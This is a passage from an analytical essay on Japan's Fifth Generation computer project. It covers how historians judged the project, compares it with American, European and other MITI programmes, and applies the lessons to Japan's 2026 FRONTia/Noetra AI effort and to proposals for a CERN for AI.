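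This is weak evidence about the Fifth Generation project in particular, because it combines the three projects and the supercomputer project may account for much of the effect. MITI also did not choose its partners at random. The firms that joined may have been those most inclined to patent, and would have filed more patents anyway.

The table shows how these judgements line up. A dash means that the verdict does not rest on that test.

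| Judge | Technical targets | Commercial use | Research and training | Effect on policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official committee | Met, apart from the speech and image interface | – | Success | A model for national projects |
| Treleaven | Speech goals too ambitious | – | Success, especially in software | Major success in Europe |
| Feigenbaum and Shrobe | Speed within the planned range | Failure | – | – |
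| Nakamura and Shibuya | – | Rejected as a test | Success | – |
| Odagiri and colleagues | – | – | Helped knowledge to spread | Doubtful as a model |
| Nakamura, Watanabe and Ouchi | – | Some gain in sales, for three projects together | More patents, for three projects together | Past success may not repeat |

### Garvey's explanation of the reputation

Only one of these judges said the project failed on any test, yet most people remember it as a failure. The historian Colin Garvey set out to explain why in *Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Fifth Generation* (2019).

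Garvey describes the project as the first large national AI programme free of both military influence and corporate profit motives. It was open and international, aimed at public goods, and had no plans for commercial products. Many American computer experts nevertheless portrayed it as a threat to their country's lead in computing and place in the world economy. Policymakers in the developed world believed them and funded their own AI projects.

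Garvey links the project's later reputation to a larger change in how Americans organised science. The project came during the shift from an older system, in which the state paid for research, to the privatised one that has since spread around the world. Ideas about economic competitiveness and national security shaped what people expected of research in those years, so a project that had never promised products could look like a failure for not delivering any.

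In the earlier essay, Garvey also accuses American computer scientists of a double standard. When the AI boom collapsed around 1990, they called the Japanese project a failure, and many claimed they had never taken it seriously. Garvey writes that none of them judged the Western programmes as strictly, although fear of Japan had been used to justify those programmes.

Part of this account is well supported. ICOT's plan did end with a prototype, which both the official committee and Fuchi treated as a way to test ideas. The *New York Times* article that did much to establish the project's reputation appeared while Americans were arguing about whether government should help companies compete, which fits Garvey's explanation.

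The claim about motives is harder to accept. The Japanese planners, quoted in the magazine *Creative Computing* (1984), wrote that their efforts would foster creative technology "for our own computer industry" and also "provide our country with bargaining power". The official committee likewise traced the project to a policy of growing as an advanced technological nation while contributing to the world. The manufacturers also owned part of ICOT. The evidence suggests that MITI sincerely wanted to do open basic research and also wanted Japanese firms to profit from it later.

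If so, the manufacturers' lack of interest counts against the project. They were best placed to use the results, because they had helped build the machines and their staff knew the software. Nobody had promised them a finished product in 1993, but a programme meant to prepare for the computers of the 1990s should probably have left them wanting to continue the work.

A simpler alternative to Garvey's explanation is that people called the project a failure because ordinary workstations had caught up with its special processors and nobody was using its applications. Those facts would have disappointed observers however research was funded. The shift towards private research may explain why commercial use became the test that everyone remembers, and why critics applied it more readily to ICOT than to programmes in their own countries, but it does not explain why the project did so poorly on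 that test.

### Donahue and Unger

Evan Donahue also thinks that Americans judged the project by the wrong standard, but he traces the misunderstanding to different ideas of AI. According to *The Next Generation Computer*, the outline of his research project at the University of Tokyo, many histories written from the viewpoint of American industry and AI research treat the Japanese project as a "puzzling failure". American visitors did not find the goals of American AI research in ICOT's work, and so did not recognise that ICOT had different ones. Donahue thinks the Japanese vision tied AI more closely to society and the economy.

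This could explain AI researchers' cool reaction. It is a weaker explanation for the reaction of specialists in logic programming such as Tick, who understood what ICOT was attempting. Donahue's text is an outline and does not yet include the visitors' reports or other evidence that would support the argument.

Donahue and Garvey disagree about MITI's motives. Donahue describes the project as a ten-year effort to overtake the American computer industry. Garvey calls that idea a misrepresentation by American experts. The truth is somewhere between the two, since the planners' own words about industry and bargaining power show an industrial ambition but no plan to dominate anyone.

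The linguist J. Marshall Unger criticised the project on different grounds. *The Fifth Generation Fallacy* (1987) links Japan's bet on AI to the Japanese writing system, whose thousands of characters made typing and data processing far more laborious than in an alphabetic script. Unger thought it was a mistake to look to AI to solve that problem. Garvey agrees that better ways of using computers in Japanese were among the project's major goals, so Unger was criticising something the planners wanted. But the book came out halfway through the project, so it criticises the premise rather than assessing the results.

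Unger's objection had nothing to do with sales, and Japanese computer scientists had doubts of their own that did not concern the market either. In 1996 the journal of Japan's Information Processing Society ran a series on the project's results and unsolved problems. One of the articles had the title *Did ICOT Conduct Research on AI?*

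## How the lessons hold up against other state programmes

The Fifth Generation project combined state direction, a ten-year plan, special hardware and an approach to AI that did not succeed. Its record alone cannot show which of these caused its problems. Other programmes of the period shared only some of these features, so comparing them with it gives a rough test of each lesson.

### The alarm abroad and what it paid for

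Feigenbaum and McCorduck made two main claims in their 1983 book, *The Fifth Generation*. The first was that knowledge engineering (putting experts' knowledge into programs) would dominate computing by the 1990s. The second was that the United States would be in deep trouble unless it organised a systematic effort to compete with Japan.

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was sceptical of the project. In his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), written for the magazine *Reason*, he argued that building parallel machines for logic programming was straightforward engineering that ICOT would almost certainly manage, but that giving computers common sense needed scientific discoveries, which nobody could schedule. When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on common sense, the answer was "no-one".

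McCarthy was right on both counts, about nine years before the results were in. His review is therefore better evidence than the verdicts of June 1992, which came after the outcome was known. He also warned Americans against answering Japan with a programme like the Apollo moon landings. Apollo's managers could plan the whole project from the start, and they cut whatever was not in the plan. In AI nobody could tell which research would matter, so he wanted researchers to propose their own goals and compete for money.

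Four large programmes followed within about two years:

- **Strategic Computing** (United States, 1983–93) cost about $1 billion. DARPA, the defence department's research agency, ran it.
- **MCC** was a consortium of American computer and chip companies in Austin, Texas, which paid for it themselves. McCarthy welcomed it. Its best-known project, Cyc, tried to give computers common sense by having people enter facts by hand, and never came into wide use.
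- **Alvey** (Britain) had about £350 million over five years, of which the government paid about £200 million. By the usual account, it got firms and universities to work together but did little for the firms' position in the market.
- **ESPRIT** (European Community) began with about 1.5 billion ECU, the forerunner of the euro, half of it from industry. It ran through several more rounds into the late 1990s, again with more success in building collaboration than in catching up with American firms.

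DARPA's Strategic Computing programme is the most useful comparison because it had similar goals but a different style of management. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's 2002 history of the programme, describes how its backers used fear of Japan to win money from Congress. DARPA wanted to develop chips, parallel computers and AI software together and combine them in applications such as a self-driving military vehicle. The vehicle worked badly. It had trouble with shadows, low sun and dirt on the road, and a new camera mount made it weave until it ran off the road.

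Other parts of Strategic Computing did well. Its chip designers used MOSIS, a subsidised service that made working chips from designs sent in by researchers and students, typically within two months and for a few hundred dollars. DART, a planning program, helped organise supplies for the 1991 Gulf War and, according to Roland and Shiman, saved the military more than the whole of Strategic Computing had cost.

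An exaggerated threat led to funding for some good work. That does not justify the alarm, because cheap chips for researchers would have been worth funding without a Japanese project.

### Was the project typical of MITI?

In 1993 the economist Gary Saxonhouse called the project "not atypical" of MITI's joint research in the 1980s and 1990s. In *What's All This About Japanese Technology Policy?*, an article in a magazine of the free-market Cato Institute, he argued that MITI had done better earlier, when Japan was catching up and could see from other countries' industries where to go next. Once Japanese firms reached the frontier, officials had no better idea than the firms of what came next.

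According to Saxonhouse, the computer manufacturers had wanted help with technology for personal computers, thought MITI's plan for the Fifth Generation project too academic, and refused to contribute any money to it. They were right about the market. But Saxonhouse also claims that the machines met none of the original goals, when they did meet the goal for speed, and lists a computer design called TRON among MITI's failures. According to Cusumano's *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology* (1989), TRON was the idea of a Tokyo University professor, and the government did not sponsor it.

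Cusumano's history also complicates the idea of a decline in the 1980s, because MITI's software projects had been going badly since the 1960s. These are the main ones:

| Project | Years | Funding (billion yen) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan Software Company | 1966–72 | 2 | Failed to produce a common programming language |
| Software packages | 1970–78 | 10 | 70 programs, most of little use |
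| Pattern recognition (PIPS) | 1971–80 | 22 | Technology that firms used in products |
| Software modules | 1973–76 | 3 | Little that customers wanted |
| Software Production Technology | 1976–81 | 7.5 | About 20 tools, not widely adopted |
| Software maintenance (SMEF) | 1981–86 | 5 | Useful experience, but no tools fit for wide release |
| Sigma | 1985–90 | 25 | Unfinished when Cusumano wrote |

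The earlier Software Production Technology project looks like a smaller version of the Fifth Generation project. Its members wrote tools for PL/I, which they chose because it seemed neutral between the two languages that dominated business and engineering, but few programmers adopted it. The tools also ran in batch mode, in which a programmer submits a job and waits for the result, just as the industry was moving to interactive terminals.

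Sigma was meant to avoid this kind of mistake by spreading existing Unix tools among Japanese software firms rather than inventing anything radical, and 189 companies took part in some way. Cusumano expected it to help for that reason, but already saw trouble in 1989, when about a dozen manufacturers were writing their own versions of its operating system and most of them were unhappy with the common standard. Sigma's reputation in Japan today is poor, which suggests that modest goals were not enough.

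PIPS, which worked on reading Japanese characters by machine, was the exception. Toshiba and Fujitsu used some of its results in products such as machines that sorted post by address. Yet Saxonhouse points out that PIPS had no joint laboratory and produced no joint patents. The firms were already working on the problem, and customers needed it solved.

MITI's record in computer hardware is better. Shimamoto (2021) compares its policies for aircraft, petrochemicals and mainframe computers in *Unintended consequences of industrial policy*, and counts only mainframes as a success. In 1960 MITI proposed a single state-sponsored company to make computers, but the manufacturers refused. MITI settled for a jointly owned computer-leasing company and subsidies for joint research, while the firms went on competing in production. From 1968 Japanese computers outsold foreign ones in Japan.

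Japan's aircraft manufacturers accepted a national company, which paid them their costs plus a profit for making parts of the YS-11 airliner. They therefore had little reason to save money or ask what airlines wanted. The company ran up large losses, which the manufacturers argued the government should cover.

The VLSI project, a chip consortium that ran from 1976 to 1979, is the most cited success. By 1987, Japan held about 80% of the world market for DRAM, the standard memory chip. But *Chips in Japan* (Negrine, Findlay and Armstrong, 2025) reports that researchers disagree about how much the consortium contributed, and that companies did not send their best people. Saxonhouse estimates that only 10 to 15% of the consortium's budget went to joint laboratories.

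The Fifth Generation project is therefore fairly typical of MITI's software projects but a poor guide to its hardware policy. Judging MITI by this project alone means relying on one bad case, though there were several others like it.

### Picking a technology and building machines for it

Private investors made much the same bet as MITI when they backed Symbolics and other American makers of LISP machines. Thinking Machines, a Massachusetts company that built parallel computers with thousands of very simple processors, went bankrupt in 1994. Neither case was purely private, since Thinking Machines relied heavily on DARPA and the LISP machines came out of a university laboratory with government funding. But investors still risked their own money on these designs and lost it, which suggests that the technology contributed at least as much as state funding to the Fifth Generation project's failure.

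The best reply is that a mistake does more damage when it is part of a national plan. When Symbolics failed, other American firms were already selling the workstations that replaced its products. A government that puts a country's effort into one design may have no such alternative.

This reply is weaker than it sounds when applied to the Fifth Generation project. MITI's money was a tiny share of the industry's research spending, and the manufacturers went on developing other computers. The project concentrated researchers more than money, because Japan had few trained computer scientists and MITI wanted many of them. The reply would be much stronger against a programme that took most of a country's AI budget or computing power.

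The lesson about special hardware is also too broad. Most AI now runs on specialised chips, above all Nvidia's graphics processors. These processors outlasted LISP machines because sales to a mass market, at first mostly people playing video games, paid for each new generation.

### Changing course, and training people

DARPA managers could drop what was failing. Four years into Strategic Computing, a new head of DARPA's computing office was about to end the contracts of two expert-system companies, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge. The programme gradually gave up on machine intelligence and turned to fast parallel computers, which found buyers. ICOT kept to logic programming throughout. Saxonhouse blames this on the manufacturers' refusal to pay, which left the project's leaders with nobody outside government to tell them they were wrong.

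I would not make too much of one contrast, so another MITI case is worth adding. — 

The directors of the Software Production Technology project also changed course in its third year, letting each firm build the tools it needed, but the results were still poor. Being able to change direction probably limits waste, but someone still has to find a better one.

The claim that a programme's benefits come as trained people and knowledge holds up almost everywhere. SMEF taught Japanese firms about Unix. The unsuccessful vehicle research under Strategic Computing led to DARPA's later races for driverless cars, which in turn led to today's robotaxis. But nearly any well-funded research project trains people, so training can count in a failed project's favour but gives little reason to choose one design over another.

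### Starting too early

The 1992 verdicts mostly overlooked timing. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), Levin and Maas argued that money speeds up research only when people can divide the problem into known tasks. They call the extent to which this is possible the problem's "surface area". If progress depends on one missing idea, extra staff have little to do. Once the main ideas are in place, thousands of people can work in parallel, and the field has reached a "runway", where a state could make rapid progress through a concentrated effort.

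Even if the United States had spent 40% of its GDP on nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still would not have had an atomic bomb by 1935. By 1942 physicists could list the remaining tasks, and the Manhattan Project succeeded with spending that peaked at about 0.4% of GDP.

Levin and Maas think DARPA wrongly believed in 1983 that it was "on the runway", meaning that it knew enough for a large, well-funded effort to succeed. *ARPA and SCI* gives figures that support this view. Existing expert systems used about 2,000 rules, and DARPA promised systems with 30,000. An earlier medical system, MYCIN, had taken 20 person-years to produce 475 rules, and at that rate 30,000 would take more than 1,200 person-years. DARPA hoped to speed this up, but nobody found out how to make so many rules work together, and the expert systems could not use the fast hardware when it arrived.

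ICOT's record has the same shape. Manufacturers could divide up the work of building parallel machines, and they built five. Nobody could divide up the problem of common sense in the same way. Timing also explains why private companies failed alongside governments, which bad judgement by officials does not. The danger is that "too early" becomes a label for anything that failed, so Levin and Maas list six signs that observers can check in advance. Here is a rough application of them:

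| Sign of a runway | Strategic Computing, 1983 | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known sub-problems | Goals listed, methods missing | Mostly for software, less for robots |
| Predictable return on resources | No | Roughly, for training larger models |
| Money can replace scarce talent | Little | To a large extent |
| Several approaches at once | Some | Yes |
| Fast feedback | No, for vehicles | Yes for code and mathematics, slower for robots |
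| Insiders act as if it is close | Some did | Yes, with very large investments |

In 2020 Levin and Maas thought the field had probably not reached the runway, partly because no AI laboratory had even multibillion-dollar annual funding. Some laboratories now have it. AI systems now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they prove important new theorems. The objection that the basic science is missing, which was decisive against Strategic Computing, is therefore weak against a state AGI programme today. It still has force for robots and for making powerful systems reliably do what their developers intend, a problem for which nobody has a list of tasks that would add up to a solution.

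A state AI programme started now risks coming too late to outspend private companies. Levin and Maas pictured a sprint 10 to 100 times larger than existing projects and too expensive for private companies, and estimated that an effort the size of the Manhattan Project would cost about $80 billion a year. The largest technology companies together already spend more than that on AI. A government could still have good reasons to run its own programme, such as security or public control.

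### FRONTia and Noetra

Japan is now trying again with a Japanese AI model to control robots, for which METI, the successor to MITI, announced ¥387.3 billion in aid on 30 June 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project* (2026). News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others* gives around ¥390 billion as the support for fiscal 2026 and ¥1 trillion as the maximum total, which has not all been granted. The project runs for five years, according to a summary of METI's statement in MLex's *Japan launches advanced AI model project for physical AI* (2026).

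Before adjusting for inflation, the first-year sum alone is about seven times what MITI spent on the Fifth Generation project over eleven years. Japanese consumer prices have risen by roughly a quarter since the middle of that project, so the adjusted ratio is a little under six.

According to GENIAC (2026), METI's generative AI programme, the project, called FRONTia, has two tracks. Noetra, a new company, develops the models, while AIST, a national research institute, leads exploratory research. The trained models' weights will be released within Japan while the project is still running, according to *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*, the project sheet from NEDO, the agency in charge.

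FRONTia avoids the Fifth Generation project's hardware mistake. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin processors, according to NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026). This makes Noetra dependent on a foreign supplier, and Nvidia will probably be selling faster processors by the time the new computing centre opens in June 2028. Until then, Noetra will use existing Japanese data centres.

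The manufacturers' attitude has changed too. They would not pay for the Fifth Generation project, but 44 companies and organisations have invested in Noetra. That is encouraging, though so many owners may want different things. The Japanese magazine FACTA wrote about this problem in *「44社出資」の利害調整／後悔の予感しかない国策AI「ノエトラ」* (2026), and predicted nothing but regret in the headline.

Noetra also resembles the YS-11 programme in relying on a single national company, but it is supposed to supply a shared model from which other firms build competing products. That is closer to the division of labour that worked for mainframes. Noetra's engineers come on secondment, as ICOT's did, so much may depend on whom the partners lend. Companies kept their best people back from the chip consortium.

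In terms of timing, FRONTia is two projects. Noetra's first task is to build a model that reasons and handles Japanese well. This is catching up along a known path, which MITI was often good at. By fiscal 2030 it aims for AI that understands physical space and the properties of objects, but the path to that is less clear and testing is slower. It would make sense to judge the two parts separately and be more willing to change the second.

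The reported yearly reviews could allow that, but they are less well established than the money or the hardware. They also would not be enough by themselves, since MITI negotiated the Fifth Generation budget every year and the project still kept its approach to the end. Reviewers need the power to move money, and they will have to resist strong rhetoric. Noetra's chief executive, Hironobu Tamba, has called the company a "last chance" for Japan (Stan, 2026, *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan*).

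### How a CERN for AI compares with the 1982 design

A CERN for AI would resemble ICOT. It would be a publicly funded central laboratory, would probably borrow many of its researchers from other institutions, and in most versions would share its results openly and leave products to others. It could therefore face the same complaint that nobody had arranged for anyone to use its work.

The differences are at least as important. One ministry controlled the Fifth Generation project, whereas several governments would have to agree on a CERN for AI. That might protect it from one country's enthusiasms but could make changing course even slower. It would also not need to design its own processors or commit to a single programming language. At CERN itself, many teams run different experiments on shared, expensive equipment, which is closer to what McCarthy recommended than to ICOT's plan.

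Matching the scale of private spending is the harder problem. Levin and Maas estimate that building CERN's Large Hadron Collider cost about $475 million a year. That was enough to build the best machine of its kind because no company was competing to build one. The same budget would pay for a good deal of safety research or shared computing for universities, but it would not allow a laboratory to keep up with the leading AI companies.
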